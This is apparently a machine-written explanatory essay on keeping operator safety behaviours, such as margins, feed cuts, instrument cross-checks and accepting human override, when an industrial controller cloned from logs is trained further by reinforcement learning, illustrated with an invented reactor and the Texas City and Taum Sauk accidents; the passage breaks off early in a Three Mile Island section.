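# Which operator safety behaviours survive when a cloned industrial controller is trained further by reinforcement learning

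## From operator logs to a controller that learns by trial

Industrial process control keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels where its owners want them. Software makes most of the second-to-second adjustments, while operators in a control room choose targets, take over during start-ups and upsets, and shut equipment down when something looks wrong. Some recent controllers learn this work in two stages. They first learn to copy operators' actions from plant records, then improve through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn a higher score.

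Operators do many things that the score doesn't measure, such as keeping clear of limits, moving slowly, shutting down early and calling for help. A *safety behaviour* here is something operators do that lowers the chance or severity of an accident, whether or not a rule requires it. It *survives* if the trained controller shows it at least as strongly as the operators did in the same conditions, on a measure fixed beforehand. Copying may well carry a safety behaviour into the controller, but whether it remains after long training for a higher score depends on how a plant divides up its control and on what each stage of training rewards.

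### The layers of a plant

The bottom layer consists of regulatory loops. Each reads a sensor and adjusts a valve, heater or pump to hold a measurement at its *setpoint*, the target value. Most use proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID dominates this layer, and that its performance depends on tuning, which is hard when the process is complex or changes over time.

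Some plants add model predictive control (MPC) above the loops. At every step, an MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate the series of moves that should cost least over the coming minutes or hours without breaking any stated limit. It makes the first of those moves, then recalculates with fresh measurements. A scheduling layer may sit above the MPC and pick setpoints according to prices and demand.

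The operator supervises all of this and can change a setpoint, switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly, or stop the unit. An alarm alerts the operator when a variable crosses a threshold, usually set some way short of real danger. The alarm doesn't change anything in the process itself, so the operator has to respond.

The last automatic layer is the *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and valves independent of the normal controller. When a variable crosses a fixed limit, the system triggers a *trip*, an automatic shutdown, whether a PID loop, a person or a neural network was running the process. A trip protects the equipment but also stops production, so operators take care to avoid causing one.

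A learned controller can be used at more than one of these levels. Bloor and colleagues think reinforcement learning best suits the scheduling layer when engineers understand the process well, with proven regulatory loops left in place underneath. They see a stronger case for learning control moves directly from plant data when no good model exists. The choice matters for safety behaviours because a controller that chooses the target temperature has far more scope for unsafe actions than one that only maintains it.

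### An invented reactor

The example used throughout is a reactor running an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction, and all its figures are invented. Heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat, so the temperature can rise out of control if cooling falls behind. Profit rises with temperature, but the safety instrumented system trips the reactor at 200 °C. Operators adjust the coolant and feed by hand and hold the temperature at a mean of 188 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C.

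The *margin* is the distance operators keep between a process variable and its limit. Here it averages 12 °C, or four standard deviations. No procedure mentions this figure; experienced operators have settled on it. If the readings followed a normal distribution, about three in 100,000 would be above the 200 °C limit. But when something like a coolant pump fails, the readings no longer come from the same distribution, which is presumably part of why operators stay so far below the limit. Operators also have *rare responses*, which are actions they take only in unusual states, such as cutting the feed when the temperature climbs and the coolant valve is already wide open.

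The arrangement is plausible, since money and safety also conflict in the simulated polymerisation reactor that Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) built for *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*. The reactor's start-up task has a target of 350 K (77 °C), and a runaway occurs at roughly 365 K. Cautious controller settings failed to bring the reactor to its target within 100 simulated hours, and aggressive ones could cause a runaway.

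### What a log holds

Each row of a plant's log has a time and typically records measurements, setpoints, valve positions and alarms. *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning* (Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) studies an outdoor algae reactor in Almería, Spain. Instruments there record pH, dissolved oxygen, temperature and liquid level every second, along with sunlight, air temperature, wind and humidity.

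Operator logs don't record the reasons for an action. If an operator on the invented reactor cuts the feed because a colleague has phoned in about a noisy pump, the log shows only a feed valve closing at a normal temperature. The log also has no score, so somebody must decide afterwards what counted as good operation and compute a number for each row.

The log rows also cluster. The conference abstract *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* notes that plants typically operate only within a specific range of desired conditions. On the invented reactor, about 95% of readings would fall between 182 and 194 °C, and hardly any above 197 °C, where a mistake would do the most harm.

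### The terms of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the plant's condition at a given moment. For the reactor, it consists of the temperature, how fast the temperature is changing, the feed rate and the coolant flow. An *action* is a control move, such as opening the coolant valve by 2%. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action or to a distribution over actions.

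In practice the controller receives only part of the state. Gil and colleagues could not measure the concentration of algae while the process ran, and in the simulated polymerisation reactor the policy does not receive the concentrations of two reacting species. An operator may act on information the sensors do not measure, and the log then contains different actions for the same recorded state, with nothing to explain the difference.

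The *reward* is the score for a single step. It can be profit per hour, or something closer to engineering. Durkin and colleagues reward each reduction in the distance from target, add a bonus for staying close to it, and deduct 1,000 for a thermal runaway. *Value* is the long-run version: the total reward to expect from a state onwards, with each later step counting a little less than the one before, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. (Bloor and colleagues write all this in terms of costs to minimise, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

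*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the logged actions. It minimises the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the logged action a in state s. It does not use the reward.

Reinforcement learning does use the reward, and its methods divide according to whose actions they can learn from. *On-policy learning* evaluates and improves a policy from data produced by that same policy. *Off-policy learning* can also use data that other policies produced, an operator's included. The difference is easiest to see in two old algorithms that update Q after every step. The on-policy one, SARSA, uses

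Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy actually takes there, and α the size of the correction. Q-learning, which is off-policy, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest Q available in s′, whatever the controller goes on to do.

Suppose the reactor is at 198 °C and the controller, which is still exploring, makes a random move one time in twenty. Some of those moves trip the reactor. SARSA includes them in its value estimates, so 198 °C gets a poor value and the policy tends to stay further away. Q-learning calculates values as if the best move always came next, so 198 °C can look good even while the reactor keeps tripping from there. Bloor and colleagues describe the SARSA result as suboptimal and suggest that this may be why process engineers have hardly used the method. Part of that suboptimality is a safety margin,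 but it shrinks as the random moves become rarer.

Among modern methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy, while soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) are off-policy. Engineers have mostly chosen off-policy methods. Bloor and colleagues list seven applications of actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of value, and six of the seven use DDPG or a close relative.

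*Offline* reinforcement learning is the extreme case of off-policy learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed log and never interacts with the plant during training. *Offline-to-online learning* trains first on a fixed dataset and then on fresh interaction with the process or a simulator. For example, Gil and colleagues' controller trained for 4,000 passes on data from a PID loop, then ran the algae reactor by day and retrained at 23:59 each night for 50 passes. They kept that number low to avoid destabilising the policy. Its store of examples began with the old PID data, which new data gradually replaced.

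The *handoff* is the point at which training stops copying the logs and starts optimising a reward on the policy's own actions. A 12 °C margin that the policy had to reproduce before the handoff remains afterwards only if the reward, the training method or the surrounding equipment preserves it.

### Why not stop at the copy

Firms have a practical reason to want operators' habits in software, because the operators are leaving. An industry statement in the trade magazine Chemical Processing lists "the aging of the human resources who ensure plant safety", and the lack of replacements, among the pressures on petrochemical companies. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, make the same case for plant start-ups and for changes from one product grade to another, which a handful of experts have long run by hand. When they retire, they take with them know-how that was largely never written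 down.

The conventional alternative is to build a model of the process and use it for MPC. This can work very well. The HOFLON paper cites polyethylene plants that report 25 to 50% faster transitions with this approach. But accurate models are expensive to build and maintain, and many units have none. The lack of models also limits training in simulation. Durkin and colleagues, in their paper on safe deployment, add that detailed simulators run slowly and still miss behaviour that appears on the real plant.

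A controller also cannot learn from scratch on the plant itself, because its early actions would be close to random, and a single bad action on an exothermic reactor can damage equipment. Starting from a policy that already behaves like an operator is much safer.

Cloning also limits how far the controller can improve on the operators. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy gives each action exactly the probability that the operators gave it, so a perfect clone of the reactor's operators would hold 188 °C, give or take 3 °C, and earn what they earned. A clone might do slightly better than the average operator by leaving out occasional slips, but its training doesn't push it towards higher profit, because profit is not in the loss. Owners who want more than their operators delivered need a second training stage that includes a reward. The method in the HOFLON paper aims to beat the best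 run in the historical data, and on average it did so in both of the paper's simulated plants.

Offline reinforcement learning can supply some of that improvement by recombining the better parts of many runs, but it is limited because the log's rows are bunched together, leaving some actions with no data. The estimated value of such an action is a guess, and an algorithm that maximises value tends to select actions whose guesses are too high. The argument for training online is that new experience corrects these errors, but the controller has to gain that experience on the process itself, or on a simulator if there is one.

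### How much of this exists in real plants

Little reinforcement learning control has moved from simulation into industrial use. Bloor and colleagues describe a persistent gap between the two, but give no counts of simulated and deployed controllers. Neighbouring fields offer firmer figures. In building control, a review by Wang and Hong found that only 11% of reinforcement learning studies had reached a real building, and *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) repeats that figure. For industrial energy systems, *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) mentions one earlier deployment, at a research factory, and otherwise finds almost nothing outside simulation.

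Controllers that run on real equipment have often learned without copying actions from operators' logs. The chemical company ENEOS Materials trained its distillation controller on a simulator built from plant data, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. A refinery controller described in the trade magazine PTQ (2025) trained on hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses PPO on a process model before fine-tuning on process data, though its case study is a textbook stirred tank. Other controllers learn only from fixed datasets, including the one Yuan, Zhang and colleagues trained for a paste thickener (a tank that settles solids out of mineral slurry) in *Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline Reinforcement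 Learning*. They trained it offline to avoid putting production at risk through trial and error.

Controllers trained on human logs and then online are rarer still. Bloor and colleagues list one by Park and co-workers, who trained a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column on records of manual operation, then tuned it online. But the first stage used offline reinforcement learning with a reward rather than cloning. Gil and colleagues cite another by Seo and co-workers, a pressure controller for a crude oil unit that learned from operators' decisions before it was retrained online.

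In many of the remaining studies, the "expert" is a PID loop or a PI loop, which lacks the derivative term. HOFLON's historical logs are about 100 simulated runs per plant under PI control, with the settings varied at random to imitate good and bad operation, although the paper opens by discussing retiring operators. The algorithm Gil and colleagues print starts from random weights and trains DDPG on PID data with a reward for small pH errors. They call their method behaviour cloning, but the algorithm never fits the PID loop's actions directly.

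In a three-day simulated test, Gil and colleagues compared the PID loop with their controller before any nightly retraining. Total valve movement was 302 under the PID loop and 150 under their controller, although the reward did not penalise valve movement. A controller can therefore learn to move the valve less than its teacher without being rewarded for it, at least in one simulation, so training does not always destroy behaviours that the reward omits.

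A PID loop does not shut down early when something seems wrong, and it has no safety margin of its own because it holds whatever setpoint it receives. Gil and colleagues kept their setpoint at pH 8 throughout. If the invented reactor ran that way, its 12 °C margin would be built into the setpoint, and a controller that only tracks the setpoint could not reduce that margin to increase profit.

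## Listing what operators do to stay safe

Before any training, engineers need to list the safety behaviours the controller should keep. Without this list, they have nothing to test the finished controller against, and they can easily pick measures afterwards that make it look good. Each entry gives the behaviour, the situation that calls for it, how it appears in the logs, a number that measures it and, if known, the reason for it.

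Some operator habits don't belong on the list. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, describe more than a week of observation at over five refineries. Where a written procedure calls for closing a valve gradually over half an hour, an operator who finds this tedious might close it in two large steps a few minutes apart, then spend hours stabilising the unit without realising that the shortcut upset it. One trainer had noticed this kind of mistake but did not intend to raise it with the operators who made it. Durkin and colleagues note that during start-ups and changes of product grade, operators sometimes overshoot a setpoint deliberately to finish sooner, because every minute of a transition produces waste. A clone will copy these habits along with the good ones, so engineers also need a list of what to remove.

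### Six classes of behaviour

Some safety behaviours consist of never taking a particular action. Krebsbach and Musliner saw control systems that would move a valve from 5% to 99% open in one step if an operator typed 99 instead of 9. Nobody does this on purpose, so a log contains no such moves, or only a few typing errors. The measure is how often the controller takes the action, as a share of the occasions when it could. Even if operators met a situation 300 times and never took the action, the usual 95% upper bound on their true rate is about 3/300, or 1%, assuming the occasions were independent. The action may also be missing because nobody had a reason to try it. Other absences are easier to check. For example, plants can record each time someone bypasses a trip, and the automation supplier Emerson recommends analysing those records for signs of weakened protection.

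The next class is *margin*, the distance operators keep between a variable and its limit, and they sometimes leave a clear record of it. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) studied a refinery distillation column under model predictive control. The controller's documentation sets a limit for each variable, but operators can enter a temporary one, usually a tighter one to steady the unit during a disturbance. In two days of hourly data, operators were holding one limit at 316 instead of 326 and another at 191.5 instead of 195 (the paper gives no units). They changed a further limit for 12 hours and then restored it. Where operators control by hand, as on the invented reactor, margin can be measured as the average distance between the readings and the limit, or as the number of minutes the variable would take to reach the limit after a particular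 failure.

*Small moves and waiting* come with experience. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reports that experienced operators change a process from one level to another smoothly and with the fewest possible actions, while beginners make the output swing around the target. The largest valve change within any five minutes distinguishes the careful valve closure from the two-step one. The two-step closure would score better on the number of actions, and total valve movement is the same for both. The inventory should also record how long operators wait after a move, compared with how long the process takes to respond.

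*Rare responses* include cutting the feed, stopping a start-up halfway and shutting down early. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Controller Guidance with Integrated Self-Supervision for Process Control*, by Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka, describes it as common practice for a skilled operator to take over when the PID loops cannot handle a disturbance, such as heavy rain or a sudden change in the feed. These responses may take up only a few dozen minutes a year. Each can be measured by how often and how quickly it follows the situation that calls for it. Operators themselves will rarely respond every time. In exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a table of representative values for safety calculations gives a trained operator a 90% chance of responding successfully, assuming clear indications, constant monitoring and more than 20 minutes to act.

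*Cross-checking instruments* is much harder to find in a log. Many of the refinery procedures that Krebsbach and Musliner describe involve taking samples and checking one reading against others, because nobody knows the exact state of the plant. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth reports from fieldwork at two Canadian nuclear plants that operators treated even routine monitoring as problem-solving. They had devised their own ways to suppress meaningless changes on the displays and make important information stand out. A log of valve positions contains almost none of this. Even handwritten readings are weak evidence that the operator was checking, since, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The log does show how operators moved the valves when two instruments disagreed. The measure is therefore the share of disagreements in which the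 controller avoids acting on the faulty reading. Engineers can create as many disagreements as they like by feeding the controller false readings in a simulator.

The last class is *handing over, asking for help and accepting override*. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and that someone monitoring an automated plant may have to call a more experienced colleague. Evidence of these behaviours can be found in shift books, phone records and switches between automatic and manual. For a controller, engineers can measure how often it alerts a person in the listed situations and how many minutes remain to act when it does. Accepting override needs a separate measure, because if a person takes over the coolant valve, a controller could undo the change by moving the feed valve. Engineers should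 therefore count opposing moves over the next ten minutes or so.

### When a behaviour has survived

To apply the definition of survival, engineers fix three things for each behaviour before training starts: a condition C, a measure M on which higher means safer, and a tolerance δ, the largest loss they would consider unimportant. They then compute

D = M(controller | C) − M(operators | C)

The behaviour survives if D is at least −δ, so a loss within the tolerance still counts as matching the operators. Both terms are estimated from limited data, so engineers can require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for D to be above −δ. A controller with very little evidence in its favour then fails because its interval is wide.

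The condition C has to describe the plant, not the controller's choices. If the engineers define an upset on the reactor as "temperature rising with the coolant valve fully open", a controller that never opens the valve beyond 98% would have no upsets by that definition, however hot the reactor became. A better definition is that the temperature will reach 200 °C within five minutes at its present rate of rise.

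Suppose the operators had 40 upsets in a year and cut the feed in 36 of them, or 90%. The trained controller has five upsets in its first year and cuts the feed in four, or 80%. Feed cuts fell from 36 to four mostly because there were fewer upsets, so the fall doesn't by itself show that the controller has lost a safety behaviour. The right comparison is between 80% and 90%, but five upsets are far too few to make it, because the 95% interval around 80% runs from roughly 38% to 96%. Engineers could start the controller in a simulator from the 40 states the operators faced, then add variations on them until the interval is narrow enough.

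If the 80% held up and the tolerance were five percentage points, the behaviour would not have survived. The plant would still be safer in an ordinary year, because the controller would leave one upset unanswered, compared with four for the operators. Owners might reasonably accept that. But the controller has fewer upsets only because it causes fewer itself. When a pump failure or a bad batch of feed causes upsets, their number will rise again and the weaker response will matter. The inventory therefore needs to record both the number of upsets and the response to each.

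Margin raises a different problem because it can be measured in degrees or in standard deviations. Suppose the reactor's limit is 200 °C, the operators ran it at a mean of 188 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the trained controller runs it at a mean of 194 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The margin has halved from 12 °C to 6 °C, but it has grown from four standard deviations to six. Engineers who hadn't chosen a measure beforehand could argue either that the margin shrank or that it grew. To choose a measure, they need to know why the operators kept a 12 °C margin.

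### Two kinds of margin

Part of an operator's margin, which we call *handling margin*, compensates for the operator's own slowness and inconsistency. People get tired, look after several units at once, and take time to notice a problem. An engineer in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* calls this margin a "safety cushion", says that its size varies with the operator's knowledge and experience, and counts removing it among the benefits of predictive control. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), an operator takes about ten minutes on average after an alarm to assess the situation, correct it and see the process turn round.

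The rest, called the *hazard margin*, covers events that would push the variable towards its limit however quickly and steadily anyone reacted. If the reactor's coolant pump fails, for example, the material already inside keeps reacting and the temperature keeps rising for a while, even if the feed stops at once. Often the event did not happen while the logs were being recorded, perhaps because it is rare, or because the operators were working before the plant was built.

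A controller can reasonably keep less handling margin than a person because it reacts within a second and varies less. In *Switching off*, Boder explains the usual reasoning behind advanced control, which is to reduce the variation and then move the average closer to the limit, like setting cruise control to 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway. The hazard margin has to stay, however, because speed and steadiness don't make a failed pump any less dangerous. Krebsbach and Musliner describe what can happen without that margin. Advanced control holds a refinery at the edge of its constraints, and when one of the controller's assumptions fails, the plant "doesn't have far to go" before it falls off a cliff. Operators then switch the controller off and begin their recovery when conditions are already close to their worst.

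That last step also limits how much handling margin a fast controller can give up. If the plan for an upset is to hand the reactor to a person, the margin must still include the ten minutes that person needs. A controller can do without that time only if it can deal with the upset itself or has an automatic system to back it up.

Engineers can't tell from logs of normal running, however many they have, how the margin divides between handling and pump failure. Suppose operators at two reactors hold 188 °C, give or take 3 °C. At the first, 8 °C of the margin is for handling and 4 °C is for a pump failure. At the second, 4 °C is for handling and 8 °C is for a pump failure. The two logs are the same as long as neither pump fails. But a new controller that needs 2 °C for handling could run the first reactor at 194 °C, keeping 6 °C of margin, and the second at no more than 190 °C, keeping 10 °C.

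Comparing shifts helps a little. If the operators with the steadiest temperatures also run closest to the limit, some of the margin is probably for handling. The margin that remains on the steadiest shift could be for hazards, plain habit, or left over from an earlier problem. Vargan and colleagues built their tool to find tightened limits that operators never restored. It calculates what each one costs and recommends that staff "move the real constraint to the ideal". That is useful for pricing a margin, but the calculation includes only the hazards already written into the documented limits. Boder similarly treats the gradual tightening of limits as a matter of training and discipline, and describes a refinery where operators had tightened them so much that the optimiser had no room left to work. But one reason Boder gives for operators switching off advanced control is that the designers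 left out a constraint the operators care about. An operator who knows a constraint is missing has a good reason to tighten the others.

### Asking for the reason

Some of the reasons for operators' safety behaviours are already documented. The US process safety rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires covered plants to document safe upper and lower limits and evaluate the consequences of exceeding them. Another US rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires operating procedures to state the conditions for an emergency shutdown and who is responsible for it. Alarm reviews can be even more useful. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) explains that a proper review documents the cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond for every alarm. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* calls for recording the operator's response time before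 setting the alarm limit. That response time is a direct estimate of part of the handling margin.

Written sources also explain some log entries that would otherwise mislead. In one refinery emergency that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a blower failed and the reaction cooled for lack of air. The temperature loop would have responded by adding hot catalyst, which would have made things worse, so the official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint. In a log, the operator appears to be asking for a colder reaction when it is already getting too cold.

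Documents go out of date, though, so someone also has to interview the operators. Krebsbach and Musliner found that plants seldom revised their procedures and that operators treated them as general guidelines, and the IChemE Safety Centre warns that at existing sites it is often unclear why an alarm exists. Boder recommends sitting down with several shift operators and asking how they run the unit in manual, which variables they move, which constraints they watch and what they do when the unit nears one. Questions about particular events probably work better than questions about general practice. *How Front-Line Professionals Use Knowledge* (He, Murungi and colleagues, 2020) studied petrochemical operators using the critical incident technique, in which people recount specific events. *Transferring Tacit Knowledge in Process Control* (Osvalder and Colmsjö, 2017) adds that expert operators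 can invent and analyse disturbances, which can reveal hazards that no log contains. Its conditions for success include saved process data from past incidents and experienced operators who are motivated and good at explaining.

Operators can also think aloud while they work. In *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, Bainbridge (1974) had experienced operators and students share out electricity among five simulated steel furnaces, within a fixed allowance for each half-hour. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, too few for correlations between displays and actions to explain much. Recordings of what they said explained much more. For example, when power use was too high, an operator might deliberately do nothing because a furnace was about to enter a stage that used less, which would look the same as inattention in a log.

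The same recordings contained few explanations of quantities. Operators explained at length which furnace they had chosen, but they usually stated the size of a change without giving a reason. Bainbridge also suspected that decisions people make often enough become habitual and go unreported. Operators settled on the size of their margins long ago, so thinking aloud may explain margins worst of all. Duncan and Praetorius (1987) warn that putting expertise into words distorts it, and propose testing operators' stated rules by using them to train other people. Engineers can run a similar check on a log. If operators say they cut the feed under certain conditions, that rule should predict the feed cuts on shifts that nobody consulted when writing it.

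Hypothetical questions should help in estimating margin, such as "If you could react instantly and never made a slip, how hot would you run it?" The difference between the answer and the limit is the operator's estimate of the hazard margin. A hazard study can check this estimate. A team goes through the unit asking what would happen if, for example, the coolant flow stopped, and engineers calculate how far the temperature would rise before the protection took effect. Accident reports from similar plants may add events that nobody on site has seen.

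Some margins will still be unexplained after this, and it is safer to count them as hazard margin until someone finds a reason not to. Keeping an unnecessary margin costs a little profit each hour, which engineers can calculate, but the harm from removing a necessary one doesn't appear until the pump fails.

### An inventory for the reactor

The table shows a finished inventory for the invented reactor, and its figures are also invented. An "upset" means that the temperature is on course to reach 200 °C within five minutes.

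| Safety behaviour | Trace in the logs | Measure | Operators' figure | Reason and its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raising the feed above 194 °C | No such move in 2,400 chances | Feed increases per chance | 0 (upper bound 0.125%) | More feed adds heat when there is least room for it (hazard study) |
| Handling margin | Part of the 12 °C gap below the trip | Degrees needed for normal swings and delay | 4 °C | Shifts differ, and people take time to react (interviews) |
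| Hazard margin | The rest of the same gap | Degrees left for a coolant pump failure | 8 °C | Temperature rises 8 °C even if the feed stops at once (hazard study) |
| Small coolant moves, then waiting | Valve positions and times | Largest change in any five minutes | 2% | Temperature takes about five minutes to respond (plant test) |
| Cutting the feed early | Feed valve closing before a trip | Share of upsets with a feed cut | 36 of 40 | A trip stops production for a day (interviews) |
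| Checking one thermometer against another | Feed held steady while the two differ by over 3 °C | Share of disagreements with no feed increase | 19 of 20 | One thermometer reads low when dirty (maintenance records) |
| Calling the supervisor | Phone records and shift book | Share of cases with a call when temperature still climbs ten minutes after a coolant move | 27 of 30 | A second person can go and look at the pump (interviews) |
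| Leaving a valve alone once a colleague has taken it | Valve switched to manual | Takeovers followed by an opposing move within ten minutes | 0 of 60 | The colleague may have seen a fault that the sensors missed (interviews) |

The handling margin is the only row where the controller need not match the operators' figure, because engineers can calculate the margin it needs from its own speed and variation. The controller running at 194 °C needs 2 °C for handling and, like the operators, 8 °C for the pump. It has kept only 6 °C of the required 10 °C, so the hazard margin has not survived, even though the controller is steadier than any operator. At 190 °C it would have the full 10 °C, and the plant would still run 2 °C hotter than before.

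## What accident investigations say about these behaviours

Accident reports help engineers judge which operator habits deserve protection, because investigators work out minute by minute what people did and what happened as a result. An inventory records what operators do and why they think they do it, but a habit with a good reason behind it can still be dangerous. People and conventional automation ran all four plants described here, without reinforcement learning, so the reports show what can happen when a safety behaviour is lost but not how often training causes the loss.

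### Texas City: a habit in most start-ups

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the events of that day in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

Operators were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet (52 m) tall after maintenance. Its level gauge covered a five-foot span near the bottom, so above about nine feet nobody could tell how full the tower was. The written procedure called for a reading of 50%, or about 6.5 feet, but the night shift filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. The liquid was actually at 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded, but nobody noticed that a backup alarm, which should have sounded at 7.9 feet, had failed.

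The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. with little information beyond a one-line logbook entry. The operator at the control board believed he had instructions not to send the heavy product to storage, so he kept the outlet valve shut while feed entered at about 20,000 barrels a day. The reading on the badly calibrated gauge drifted downwards as the liquid warmed, which he expected during a start-up. At 11:50 a.m. the gauge read 88%, or 8.4 feet, when the real level was 98 feet. At 1:04 p.m. it read 78%, but the real level had risen to 158 feet.

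By then the operator had opened the outlet, but at first this made the contents swell faster, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top into the pipe that led to the relief valves. The valves opened for six minutes and sent about 51,900 gallons into an old vent system with no flare to burn it off. Some of it shot out of the stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour.

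CSB also examined computer records of all 19 start-ups in the previous five years, including the fatal one. In 15 of them the level had risen beyond the range of the gauge, and in eight it had stayed there for over an hour. The high-level alarm had gone off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times. Operators kept the level well above the low limit because it swung violently during start-ups. If it fell too far, the furnace would lose its flow of liquid, which could damage the furnace tubes and would stop the start-up. CSB concluded that operators understood the danger of a low level but not of a high one.

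Operators filled the tower past the top of the gauge in about four start-ups out of five, so a policy cloned from these logs would learn to do the same. A survival test that measured only the distance from the low limit would pass this habit as a healthy margin. An inventory therefore needs to measure each margin against both the low and high limits.

When people break a rule many times without harm, breaking it comes to seem normal, which safety researchers call the *normalisation of deviance*. Nobody at Texas City investigated any of the 18 earlier start-ups, even though the pressure in two of the recent ones had probably been high enough to open the relief valves. Managers had access to the computer records but didn't know about the deviations, and they let operators mark any step of the procedure "not applicable". The procedure was out of date and ignored the level swings, so operators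 had worked out their own method, and CSB did not blame this on incompetence. It cites the psychologist James Reason, who calls such departures "necessary violations" because people need to make them to get the job done. Comparing a log with the written procedure will find these departures, but it won't show which are dangerous.

At Texas City, operators also failed to cross-check their instruments. At 10:10 a.m. the readings showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, though probably nothing was leaving. Even at the displayed rates, roughly 2,000 barrels should have built up in three hours, yet the level reading was falling. The display didn't make the imbalance obvious, the procedure didn't require the calculation, and the operator was working his 29th 12-hour shift in a row. A controller could compare the two flows every second, but it wouldn't learn to do so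 from the logs of operators who didn't, so engineers would have to build the check in.

### Taum Sauk: a margin inside a faulty gauge

Nine months later, on 14 December 2005, the mountaintop reservoir at Missouri's Taum Sauk plant overfilled while its sensors also read too low. The plant stores energy by pumping water up to the reservoir and later releasing it through turbines. Water ran over the reservoir's wall and washed away the rock embankment. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, sending more than a billion gallons through a state park and injuring a family, according to the Southeast Missourian.

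The margin here was *freeboard*, the height of the wall above the water. An investigation team from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such dams, found in *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach of the Upper Dam* (2006) that the owner, AmerenUE, had historically kept at least two feet of freeboard at the lowest part of the wall, but only about one foot after an overhaul in late 2004.

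Nobody seems to have decided to halve the margin between the water and the top of the wall. AmerenUE explained that the old gauge had sunk by about a foot as the wall settled, so when operators filled the reservoir to a reading of 1,596 feet above sea level, the water was at about 1,595. After the overhaul gave them accurate markings, they kept filling to 1,596, which raised the water by about a foot.

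A cloned controller could lose margin in the same way before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose the invented reactor's thermometer read 3 °C too high while the logs were being recorded. When it showed 188 °C, the reactor was at 185 °C, so the operators had 15 °C of margin instead of 12 °C. If someone fixes the thermometer and the controller keeps copying the operators' 188 °C, the extra 3 °C disappears. Engineers need to compare calibration records from the period of the logs with the instruments the controller will use.

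The new level sensors at Taum Sauk soon began to read low. They sat in long pipes down the inside of the reservoir, and the installers had not bolted the pipes to the concrete because the holes would have pierced a new waterproof liner. The pipes bent out of line and lifted the sensors. Staff noticed the movement in early October and lowered the pumps' automatic shutoff levels by two feet, but by mid-December the sensors were reading about four feet too low. On the morning the reservoir failed, an operator stopped the final pump by hand at a reading of 1,593.7 feet, just before the automatic stop at 1,594. Stopping short of the automatic limit is a cautious habit, but the real level was about 1,597.7 feet, above the lowest part of the wall at 1,597.0.

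Other readings had already shown the error. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), an independent panel appointed by FERC, report in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* that on the previous morning a gauge in the pipe to the power station indicated a water level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. That night, the indicated level rose by about one foot while both pumps ran for 20 minutes. FERC's team calculated that it should have risen by at least 2.5 feet. The control system recorded the rate of rise but had no alarm for implausible rates.

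Two backup probes were meant to stop the pumps if water reached them. In the original design they sat at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either one could trigger the shutdown. Within months a contractor had changed the logic so that both had to stay wet for a minute, apparently to avoid false trips. Somebody also raised the probes, though there is no record of when or why. The upper one ended up at about 1,597.7 feet, higher than 33 of the wall's panels, so water could pour over the wall without triggering a shutdown. Owners who let a controller run closer to a limit because they are relying on a backup trip should first check the level at which it will actually trip.

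Even the original one foot of freeboard was too little for these instruments. According to FERC, the sensors' normal error, before any pipe moved, was up to 0.58 feet in either direction, more than half of the freeboard.

### Three Mile Island: guarding against the wrong danger

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania worried about overfilling a tank called the *pressuriser*, and this worry led to the damage. The plant's reactor uses water at over 500 °F (260 °C), which stays liquid only under high pressure. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that the pressuriser keeps the pressure right by holding part water and part steam, with the steam acting as a cushion. If the tank fills completely, which operators call "going solid", the cushion is gone and a small disturbance can make the pressure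 jump, so keeping the water level within its band is a sensible rule.

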